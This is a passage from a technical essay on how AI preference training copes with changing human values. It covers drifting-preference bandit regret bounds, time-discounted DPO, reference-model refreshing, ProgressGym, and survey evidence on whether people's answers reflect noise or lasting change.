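Breaking them is not enough to make a learner fail, because the impossibility proof also requires drastic reversals in about half of all rounds. Public opinion doesn't change like that. But if every round brings a different user, the two tables could describe two kinds of people instead of two states of opinion. B would then be a compromise that hardly bothers anyone, and single comparisons from strangers would never reveal this. Asking each person the same question twice would help, because people would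 always repeat their choice between A and C but would repeat choices involving B only about half the time.

Regret can also be measured against the Borda winner, the answer with the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen answer. A Borda winner exists even when preferences run in a cycle. Suk and Agarwal (2024) prove a regret of order (K·L̃)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) against it without either condition, where L̃ now counts significant shifts by the Borda measure. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For K = 10 answers and L̃ = 10 shifts in T = 10,000 rounds, the rate comes to about 2,150, compared with 1,000 for the rate that needs both conditions.

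Under the Borda measure, B is no longer safe. In the earlier tables, it beats a random answer half the time, while the current winner does so about 67% of the time. The constant alternation therefore counts as real change, and the guarantee allows a large loss. The Borda winner also depends on which answers are on the list, so adding several poor variants of one answer can change the result.

The same paper offers a compromise that keeps the Condorcet winner. It requires the winner to do at least as well against every answer as any other answer does, but allows cycles among the other answers. This requirement rules out some pooled preferences, including the cycle above. The rate in T is again T^(2/3).

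### Several imperfect raters

Developers often collect choices from several sources at once, such as paid annotators, experts and other AI models. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume one fixed ideal set of preferences and that every source departs from it. In each round, M sources compare the system's latest output with one from a fixed reference system. For each source, the differences between its choice probabilities and the ideal ones total at most ω over the whole run.

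Over T rounds, their algorithm has a regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and fixed quantities, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. For T = 10,000 and ω = 50, this gives 50 + 50 with four sources and 10 + 50 with a hundred. Adding sources doesn't reduce ω, because they may all share the same bias. Pooling the choices as though they were unbiased can lead to a regret as large as ω·√T, or 5,000 in this example. The algorithm avoids this by weighting comparisons differently, which limits how much the errors can build up.

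Drift differs from rater error because the ideal itself changes. Suppose users permanently change one choice probability by 0.1. This adds 0.1 to the variation budget V_T only once. Measured against the old ideal, it adds 0.1 to ω every time that comparison comes up, or 100 after 1,000 such comparisons. A method built for imperfect raters would treat the users' new preference as a growing error and try to limit its influence. If a rater were biased, a method built for drift would follow the bias as if users' preferences had changed.

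## Can a language model be trained on preferences of different ages?

A developer can train a language model on old and new preferences together by recording the date of each comparison and giving older ones less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) did this with a popular training method in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, and their models followed current preferences much better when old data contradicted new data. But they simulated every change in preference, and no published experiment appears to have trained a language model on comparisons that real people made at widely different dates.

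### A chatbot as its own reward model

The method they adapted is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Ordinary preference training maximizes a score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this training. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives answer a to question x with probability

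π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·e^(r(x,a)/τ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives τ·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and the lead of answer a over answer a′ is

h = τ·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − τ·log[π(a′|x)/π_ref(a′|x)]

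DPO adjusts the chatbot's probabilities to make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. It minimizes Σ log(1 + e^(−h_i)), where h_i is the lead of the chosen answer in comparison i. With τ = 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used for language models, a lead of 1 means that the chosen answer has become 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. Shifting the probability of each word in a 200-word answer by about 5% is enough to produce this change.

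Every comparison counts equally in this sum. If users in 2016 preferred the answer that named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and recent users prefer the one that names Cyril Ramaphosa, DPO treats the contradiction as noise. If each answer wins the same number of comparisons, DPO learns that people are indifferent between them.

### Adding a discount

The version by Son and colleagues, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, assumes that the score of an answer depends on the time t as well as the question. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to the scores at time t. The developer wants the scores at the present time T, so older comparisons count for less:

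loss = Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1)·log(1 + e^(−h_i))

Here t_i is the time step of comparison i, and the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The newest data, from step T − 1, have full weight. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13 or 14 steps. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. The discount adds almost no computation to training.

Suppose people answer the same question in each of 100 time steps, and everyone's preference reverses at some point. A model that fits the weighted data exactly will predict the new preference with a probability equal to its share of the total weight:

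| Preferences reverse at step | Predicted chance of the new preference, DPO | Predicted chance, NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If the reversal came in the last 13 steps, even the discounted model would still favor the old answer.

To choose the discount, Son and colleagues recommend

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B is the path length of the weights on those features. In their synthetic test, d is 8 and T is about 100. The weights stay fixed for 33 steps, turn through a quarter circle of radius 2 over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. B is therefore about 3.1, which gives γ ≈ 0.94 and a memory of about 1/(1 − γ) = 16 steps. The final third of the data then has 89% of the weight and the first third only 1%.

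### What the theorem covers

Regret here is the difference in expected reward between the best model and the trained model at time T alone. Son and colleagues prove that it is at most of order d·√B·n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2), so halving the regret bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four.

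The theorem assumes that the developer knows B. If she guessed a value ten times too low in the synthetic test, γ would be 0.98 and the memory would be 50 steps, long enough to reach well into the period of change.

The theorem also assumes that the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of time steps. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B also grows in proportion to n, and the stated order becomes d·n^(1/4), which increases with more data and so guarantees nothing. The longer formula behind it gives a tighter bound of about (dB/T)^(1/4) + d·√(B/T), leaving out constants. This bound depends on movement per step, so it stays level under steady drift. Collecting data for longer still doesn't reduce the regret, as in the general theory of moving targets.

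The proof does not cover language models. It applies only to models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training a language model can change the features too.

Even a perfectly trained model would match people's preferences only as of the day it was trained. Son and colleagues train the model once and deploy it unchanged, so they acknowledge that future users will get a model aligned with past preferences. Discounting old training data removes the lag which that data causes, but the developer still has to retrain the model as preferences keep changing.

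A developer can also use dates to estimate the whole history of preferences at once. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* fits a separate set of weights for every period and adds a penalty for differences between neighboring periods. In its simulations of resource allocation, this avoided both the slowness of a single fixed estimate and the erratic results of estimating each period alone. The fitted history would also give the developer a rough value for B, though noise in the estimates could make preferences seem to change more than they did.

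### Experiments with simulated drift

The synthetic test had 20 comparisons per time step and 16 possible answers. Son and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of new comparisons in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. NS-DPO stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Above 0.97, it became more like ordinary DPO, which did worst. A sliding window of 33 steps, which exactly covers the final stable period, reached a similar accuracy but took longer to train. Windows long enough to include the period of change did worse.

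For language models, they used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and three kinds of simulated change over 100 time steps.

In the first experiment, the preferences came from surveys of public opinion in different countries. The first third of the data used American answers, the middle third shifted gradually to answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the last third used only the second country's answers. NS-DPO's accuracy on new questions was above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods without a discount. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the role of dates, made no meaningful difference. Blending two countries' answers is like slowly replacing American users with German ones, so the experiment models a changing population rather than people changing their minds. It also used only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage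 points, whereas a developer's real data would include many questions on which opinion had hardly moved.

In the second, one published reward model supplied the preferences before a certain step and another supplied them afterwards. The researchers varied the share of the 10,000 training comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed. When this share was 70% or less, discounting made little difference. When it was higher and the switch came late, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, while NS-DPO stayed above the 50% expected from guessing.

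The third used 15,000 training comparisons and switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. Across the two experiments with reward models, NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points in the most extreme cases. It was over 10 points when the change from helpfulness to safety was gradual. But for the helpfulness and safety data, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the step at which preferences changed, which a developer would not normally know. They set γ so that comparisons from that step had a weight of 1% or less.

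Discounting did no visible harm when preferences never changed, but that probably depends on having plenty of data. With γ = 0.95 over 100 steps, the 10,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much statistical information as 3,900 equally weighted ones. Losing the same share could matter for a topic with only a few dozen comparisons.

These experiments show that the method works when preferences change in the way its designers arranged, but not how often real preference data contain contradictions that large. Keswani and colleagues point out that studies of human preferences often rely on snapshots, which can't show whether the same people would answer differently later. A realistic test would train a model on several years of comparisons and check how well it predicts those from the latest few months. It would also need similar pairs of answers at different dates. Chatbots improve, so people's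 choices may change only because they are offered different answers.

### When the reference model is out of date

The penalty in DPO ties the chatbot to a reference model. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that such a penalty limits how far training moves a model but does not repair outdated preferences. The penalty can also slow adaptation. Suppose the reference model gives a gentle answer 90% of the time and a blunt one 10% of the time, but users now prefer the blunt answer by 1 point of reward. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the best model's odds of giving the blunt answer are e² ≈ 7.4 times the reference model's, which raises the probability from 10% to 45%. The chatbot still gives the gentle answer 55% of the time, so it loses about 55 points of reward over 100 rounds.

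If the developer instead uses each new model as the reference for the next round, the odds of the blunt answer rise by the same factor each round. Its probability goes from 45% to 86% and then 98%, and the total loss is only about 0.7.

*ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called EvoDPO. After each phase of training, EvoDPO replaces the reference model with a newer one if the newer one scores better and is within a set distance of the current reference. The limit applies to each replacement separately, so a series of small changes can still move the model far from where it started.

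In their theory, a fixed reference can cause a loss that grows in proportion to time, while regret can grow more slowly with a regularly refreshed one. For a learner that uses the latest W comparisons, the bound is mainly W·B + T/√W, ignoring logarithms, where B is again the total movement of the weights. Choosing W = (T/B)^(2/3) gives B^(1/3)·T^(2/3), the same rate as for slope readings with a known variation budget. Refreshing the reference therefore removes an extra source of error, but under steady drift the average loss still never disappears.

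The proof also assumes that the probability of every answer stays above a fixed minimum, and repeatedly refreshing the reference can break this assumption. After ten rounds in the example, the odds are about 54 million to one in favor of the blunt answer. If users then went back to preferring the gentle answer, it would take another ten rounds to return to the starting odds. With the original fixed reference, the assistant would switch back at once.

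Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes an idealized learner with a finite list of answers, and that it leaves out EvoDPO's actual rule for accepting a new reference and its approximate measure of distance. They do not present the theory as a guarantee for training a full language model, and they consider it most meaningful when drift is slow.

Their experiments provide little evidence about human preferences, because the preference labels came from computer programs that scored the model's solutions to technical tasks. In the task closest to the theory, a bandit problem with drifting rewards, the average regret was 0.5023 both with and without refreshing the reference. The complete ATLAS system, which adds larger language models to suggest improvements, reduced it to 0.4993. Refreshing did help in a physics task, where it cut the error to about a fifth.

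### Following nine centuries of moral change

History contains larger changes in values than any log of chatbot use. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st and used them as stand-ins for people of the time. They then tested whether an assistant could adapt as the stand-ins changed from one century to the next. To measure how similar the assistant's values were to the stand-ins', the researchers represented each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews.

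In the Follow test, the assistant is trained on the current century's preferences and has to match them. In the Predict test, it is trained on the same preferences but gets more credit for matching later centuries. The simplest approach retrains the assistant on the latest preferences at each step. The alternative extends recent trends by two centuries before retraining. For example, if the stand-ins have just switched which of two answers they prefer, a straight-line forecast gives that comparison five times the weight of one where their preference stayed the same.

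| Training method | Approach | Follow | Predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | latest preferences | 7.0 | 31.7 |
| DPO | straight-line forecast | 6.7 | 30.1 |
| with a reward model | latest preferences | 4.3 | 23.3 |
| with a reward model | straight-line forecast | 6.8 | 29.5 |

Higher scores are better, and a Follow score cannot exceed nine. The table gives the better of two versions of each approach, one that continues from the previous century's model and one that starts afresh. With DPO, using the latest preferences did slightly better than forecasting on both tests, even the one designed to reward forecasting. With a reward model, forecasting did much better.

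Unstable training may explain much of that difference. Qiu and colleagues also tested a simpler forecast that, by their formula, repeats the latest preferences. It should therefore match the approach that uses those preferences directly. It nearly did with DPO, but with a reward model and continued training it scored 0.6 on Follow, while the direct approach scored 3.6. They report that some training runs damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, which lowers the scores for reasons unrelated to values.

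They call the results exploratory and acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The texts are also overwhelmingly in English. The tests use nine steps of a century each, which gives little evidence of whether an assistant could keep up from one year to the next. A third test, Coevolve, lets the assistant influence the stand-ins' values as well as learn from them.

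### Keeping some preferences and dropping others

A discount based only on age can greatly reduce the weight of preferences that people still hold. Suppose a developer last collected comparisons about a rare medical emergency 60 steps ago. With γ = 0.95, those comparisons now have about 5% of their original weight, even if nobody's view of a good answer has changed.

*LifeAlign* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to preserve what a model learned from earlier preferences while it adapts to new ones. It reports better results than earlier methods at both. But remembering old preferences is only desirable if people still have them. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, argues that the main problem with changing preferences is conflict between old and new, not just forgetting. A developer has to decide which values to preserve, which to update,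 and which to apply only in some contexts, and can't do so from the dates of the preferences alone. For example, if users choose polite refusals less often than they used to, that might justify changing the assistant's tone without changing what it refuses to do.

Some newer methods are designed to adapt without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from examples in its prompt, so a developer could replace the examples when preferences change. The method also uses people's response times, because choices alone are not enough to recover the reward scores in this setting. Response times can help because people tend to decide faster when one answer is clearly better. The chatbot would still need some way to use the updated scores.

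*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds a time discount to preference training to handle preferences that change within a single conversation, such as when a user asks for a long explanation and later wants short replies. This is useful, but it doesn't determine how a developer should weigh comparisons from different years.

### How often developers change the rules

Companies also write documents describing how their models should behave, and revising these is another way to update the target. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions to its document, the Model Spec, on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and on August 18, 2026. The first three came about seven weeks apart, and the fourth followed after eight months.

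Most of these changes concerned new products or risks. The September revision added rules for agents that act on a user's behalf, the October revision expanded the guidance on mental health and emotional reliance, and the December revision added principles for users under 18. The August revision clarified how models should interact with teenagers and respond to false premises. Only the September entry mentions input from the public, which OpenAI gathered through a process called Collective Alignment. The number of revisions is a poor measure of how fast values change, because a new rule about agents may reflect what people would have wanted all along.

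OpenAI changes ChatGPT's tone more often. Between January 22 and May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced five updates to the style of its default models. The January update made the model more conversational, and the February one made it more measured and grounded. In March, OpenAI said that an update directly reflected user feedback. It is unclear whether users' tastes had changed or the earlier versions had missed what they wanted.

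Anthropic first published its constitution, which sets out the values of its Claude models, in May 2023 and released a new version on January 21, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason for the revision was that Claude had trouble applying the old instructions to new situations. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move away from a simple list of principles. The new version relies more on explaining reasons, which could help a model handle unforeseen circumstances but would not reveal that public opinion had changed.

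Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. This offers an alternative to discounting old rankings. When the rules change, a developer can rank the old pairs of answers again under the new rules, so that the training data are only as out of date as the rules.

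Keeping the rules current requires asking people what they want. When OpenAI released an earlier version of the Model Spec for anyone to reuse, it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. Some changes drew on their views, but OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A random sample of 1,000 can measure the public's support for a rule to within about three percentage points. For tracking opinion, choosing people who represent the public and asking them the same questions again later would matter more than recruiting a much larger group.

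### Do models' opinions lag behind the public's?

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared language models' estimates of public opinion with three successive waves of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and ethics. They used 75 questions that appeared in all three waves and asked each model to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. The estimates from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the latest wave. The researchers suggest this is because recent annotators supplied most of the human feedback and more text is available from recent years.

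This is evidence that the models' answers do not reflect the opinions of a decade or two ago, but it cannot show whether they are up to date. Interviewers collected the latest wave between 2017 and 2022, and GPT-5 came out in 2025. A model that still reflected the opinions of 2022 would also match that wave best. The comparison covers only countries whose opinions the models already represented fairly well, apparently judged by the latest wave, which may bias the result toward that wave.

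Scores differed substantially between countries. In the latest wave, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who wants a model to reflect its users' current opinions may therefore gain more by representing neglected countries than by updating its data on countries it already represents well.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tested whether models matched annual surveys of computer security staff better in some years than in others. Models matched the human answers poorly in every year, with no consistent trend, even allowing for each model's approximate training cutoff. The questions were for specialists, so the result may not apply to public opinion. To measure a lag directly, researchers would need to take questions on which opinion changed after a model's training data ended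 and check whether the model matched the older answers better than the newer ones.

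## When one person's answer changes, have their values changed?

A changed answer usually doesn't mean that a person's values have changed. People often answer the same question differently within days, and most of the changes that surveys record do not last. Some do last, however, and small lasting changes can add up over decades. A single changed answer is not enough to distinguish a lasting change in values from random variation.

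### What repeated questions can show

Suppose a user says how frank she wants the assistant to be, and k weeks later she says so again. Each answer y is her own target plus an independent error of variance σ². The expected squared difference between the two answers is

E(y_{t+k} − y_t)² = 2σ² + E(θ_{t+k} − θ_t)²

Each answer contributes one σ², and any movement of the target comes on top. With pure noise, the result is 2σ² whether the gap is a week or ten years. If the target follows a random walk, moving up or down by a typical distance w each week, the result is 2σ² + w²k. If it moves steadily by v a week, the result is 2σ² + v²k². With a typical error of 0.1, random steps of 0.01 or steady steps of 0.001:

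| Gap between answers | Pure noise | Random walk | Steady movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 |
| 10 weeks | 0.0200 | 0.0210 | 0.0201 |
| 1 year | 0.0200 | 0.0252 | 0.0227 |
| 5 years | 0.0200 | 0.0460 | 0.0876 |

After ten weeks the three cases still look almost the same, and waiting longer helps much more than asking more people. To distinguish the random walk from noise by two standard errors, a researcher comparing ten-week gaps with one-week gaps would need about 8,300 pairs of answers at each gap. With one-year gaps instead of ten-week gaps, she would need about 320, and with five-year gaps about 30.

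The test also works for choices between two replies. The squared difference is then 1 if the choice changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the share of choices that change. A person whose chance of picking the gentle reply stays at p will change her choice with probability 2p(1 − p), however far apart the two choices are.

Asking a third time is another check, because a change caused by noise tends to reverse. If noise alone moved a user's answer up by 0.2, her next answer will be 0.1 lower on average. If her target really moved up by 0.2, her next answer will stay the same on average.

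Memory can make noise look like drift. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it, so changes become more common as the memory fades, even if her values stay the same. A mood that lasts for weeks has a similar effect because it makes answers given close together more alike. In both cases, the squared difference between two answers rises with the time between them and then levels off, whereas under a random walk it keeps rising. A researcher therefore needs to compare answers across at least three different time gaps, including a long one.

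### Choosing who gets a kidney

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues has many repeated questions but only short gaps between them. Its results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between two patients, each described by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the facts shuffled to make them less likely to be recognized.

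The rate of 6 to 20% measures how often people departed from their own more common answer, which makes their answers look steadier than they were. If someone departs 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same case, picked at random, will differ about a third of the time. Someone who finished three sessions answered each repeated case six times. If she had chosen by coin toss every time, she would have departed from her more common answer only 34% of the time on average.

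Participants departed from their usual choice more often when the facts pulled in different directions, and when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this for a person with fixed values who faces a close call. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern in two earlier studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks, though it analyzed only 19 people in one and 52 in the other. Participants departed from their usual choice in roughly 10 to 18% of answers to controversial cases, but in no more than about 1% of answers to uncontroversial ones. In the larger study, they took longer over the departures than over their usual answers, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Close calls also reveal the most about how a person weighs the facts, so a learner has to rely on unstable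 answers for much of its most useful information.

To find out whether people's reasoning had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so timing accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in agreement. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days, so it is unknown whether they would have returned to their earlier reasoning a month later.

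Errors in fitting can explain more than half of the disagreement between such models. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser that always applied the same fixed list of rules, then fitted models to its choices in different sessions. Those models agreed with each other on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for real participants. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person with fixed values and some noise in her answers would also fall short of 88%, because the simulated chooser had no noise. The fall in agreement over time is better evidence of drift, though still weak, because neither fitting errors nor independent noise should grow with the time between sessions.

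### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures: how stable their answers to repeated cases were, and how well their session models agreed. Splitting at the median guaranteed that about half the participants would count as unstable on each measure.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
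| stable | stable | 147 | they relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| stable | unstable | 49 | the same, from a more complicated starting point |
| unstable | stable | 55 | little change; they kept weighing many facts |
| unstable | unstable | 153 | the weights they gave to the facts kept shifting |

People in the first two rows may have simplified their reasoning because they were tired, or because they had worked out what they thought. Their choices fit both explanations. The shifting weights in the last row are also hard to interpret, because the measure behind them adds up the squared changes from each session to the next. That total can only grow, even if the changes are just noise. Comparing the first session's weights with the last session's would be a better test of drift.

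The people in the last row were also much harder to predict. When a neural network was trained on a single person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. When a version of GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

Most of this extra error looks like noise. In the regression for networks trained on the first session, error was already about 10 points higher for people unstable on both measures at the start of the later comparisons. It then rose by only a few points in either group, though about twice as fast in the unstable group. The pattern was less regular for networks trained on other sessions. In the unstable group, error grew significantly with the number of comparisons since training for three of the four training sessions. Retraining these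 networks every day would remove some of the error, but most of it would remain.

### Do changed opinions last?

Sociologists have studied the same problem over years instead of days. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two simple models of how person i answers a question at time t:

active updating: y_{i,t} = y_{i,t−1} + ν_{i,t}

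settled dispositions: y_{i,t} = U_i + ν_{i,t}

Here ν is whatever affects the answer at that moment, such as a news story or a conversation, and U_i is the person's fixed tendency. Under active updating, that influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so it lasts. Under settled dispositions, the next answer starts again from U_i. If the influences are independent and average zero, answers follow a random walk under active updating and vary randomly around U_i under settled dispositions. A person with settled dispositions can still give very inconsistent answers, because ν can be any size in this model.

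Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does, whereas if their dispositions are settled, both should predict it equally well.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, put both possibilities into one equation:

y_{i,t} = α_t + ρ·y_{i,t−1} + U_i + ε_{i,t}

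The term α_t lets the average answer shift between interviews, ρ measures how far the previous answer carries over into the next, and ε is the temporary part. Setting ρ to zero gives a model of settled dispositions. They fitted versions with and without ρ to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The data came from three groups of people, each interviewed three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Most questions appeared in all three groups, which made 536 data sets.

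They chose between versions using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A settled version won in 71% of the data sets and an updating version in 16%, and the rest were too close to call. Across all three groups, 69 questions consistently favored settled dispositions and only three consistently favored updating. Those three were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring about the method, because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so a changed answer should last.

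These percentages are shares of data sets, so they do not mean that 71% of people never change their minds. The method can't count the people who changed for good, and it can easily miss a few of them among many respondents who waver. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that lasting change may be too rare to detect in some of these samples. Their data also cover only about four years, and a major event outside that period could still change opinions that looked settled during it.

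*Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* (Kiley, 2021) finds a similar pattern across 544 questions from ten panels. People's attitudes are stable on average over the long term but often very unstable in the short term, although some people hold steady on any given issue. A log of recent feedback would therefore contain many changed answers even if most users' underlying views stayed the same.

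### Slow change over longer gaps

Lasting change is easier to see in studies that follow people for longer. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 33 long-running panels, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk appetite. The correlation between a person's earlier and later answers, given up to 20 years apart, fell substantially as the gap grew. If the answers had varied only because of random noise, the correlation would have stayed level.

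They describe the fall with a formula that separates noise from lasting change. After t years, the correlation is

r(t) = R·[1 − c·(1 − s^t)]

R is the reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Of those reliable differences, c is the share that can change, and s is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next. Random error lowers the correlation by the same factor at every gap t, while lasting change lowers it further as t grows.

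This formula shows how both sets of findings can be right. R averages 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. If c is 0.5 and s is 0.9, the correlation is 0.55 after two years, 0.51 after four and 0.34 after twenty. A survey with three interviews over four years could easily miss the small early drop, even though the drop over twenty years is obvious.

Lasting change is also more common among some people and in some parts of life. Kiley and Vaisey found somewhat more of it among younger adults, and more in public behavior, such as attending church, than in private attitudes. Bagaïni and colleagues similarly found that people's stated willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age. An assistant for students may therefore need to stop relying on old answers sooner than one for people in their fifties.

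Appetite for risk is a narrow subject, though, and moral or political values may change at a different speed. Correlations also miss any change that everybody shares. If every respondent became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not fall, even though the preferences an assistant should serve would have changed. The squared difference between each person's earlier and later answers would reveal this change.

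Reliability also depends heavily on how people are asked. It averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 for tasks in which people choose between gambles or make similar decisions. Three quarters of the differences between people on such a task are therefore random error. People also make choices when they compare chatbot replies, so developers shouldn't assume that these comparisons reveal more than direct questions do. Measures that combined several items were considerably more reliable than single items.

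### Judging the same item twice

People who label data for AI systems are no more consistent. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to repeat four labeling tasks after two weeks. The tasks included spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On average, people repeated their earlier label 74% of the time, while two different people agreed 67% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier labelers disagreed, so typical items would probably produce fewer changes.

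Abercrombie and colleagues also cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the time between their answers grew. In one, which tested gaps of a week, two weeks and a month, people matched the words of a sentence to those of its translation. A change in values is unlikely to explain inconsistency on that task. Fading memory is a likelier cause, and it could produce the same pattern in a study of moral choices.

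The direction of the changes can help distinguish a change in values from noise. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled examples of a figure of speech in research papers, and each saw 80 of them again without being told. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which is the balance that noise would produce. If that person had been losing patience with the figure of speech, most of these switches would have been toward "annoying".

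There is very little direct evidence for chatbot replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of replies again after three days, and they preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had called one reply only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. A reward model that counts every comparison equally gives those slight preferences as much weight as strong ones.

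### When there was no view to change

A person may give different answers because she never had a view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and often construct one from whatever comes to mind at that moment. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A user had typed "Hello", and the chatbot had replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The average score is 53, but there is little reason to think it describes anything the rater wanted.

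Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in 14. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They thought only one case showed a genuine view that was still forming. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general.

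Inconsistent answers don't necessarily average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. But if the pattern is real, a change in who does the rating could look like a change in what the public considers harmful.

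### What confusing noise with drift costs

Suppose each piece of feedback is a yes or a no, which the assistant records as 1 or 0, and the public is evenly and permanently split. The target is then 0.5 and the noise σ² is 0.25. A developer who sees the answers changing and assumes that the public is changing its mind might choose a step size η of 0.1. From the noise part of the earlier error formula,

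typical error = √(ησ²/(2 − η)) = √(0.025/1.9) ≈ 0.11

The assistant therefore keeps fluctuating around a fixed target, with a typical error of about 0.11. If the developer had treated the changes as noise and averaged the last 1,000 answers, the typical error would have been about 0.016, roughly one-seventh as large.

The opposite mistake, treating a real change in values as noise, can be just as bad. If the target moves steadily by 0.2 over those 1,000 answers, their average ends up 0.1 behind it. A step size of about 0.009 would reduce the typical error to 0.04.

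The developer could estimate how fast users' preferences are changing by asking a few hundred users the same questions again after a month, a year and several years. Developers rarely collect such data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often labelers agreed with themselves.

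## How fast does public opinion move, and could a system keep up?

Average opinion in the United States usually moves by a fraction of a percentage point a year. Individuals' answers vary much more, but most of that variation cancels out in an average over thousands of people. An assistant would need surprisingly few answers to track only one such average. Tracking opinion is much harder with thousands of questions, groups whose views change faster than the whole public's, and feedback from people who don't represent the public.

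### Typical rates

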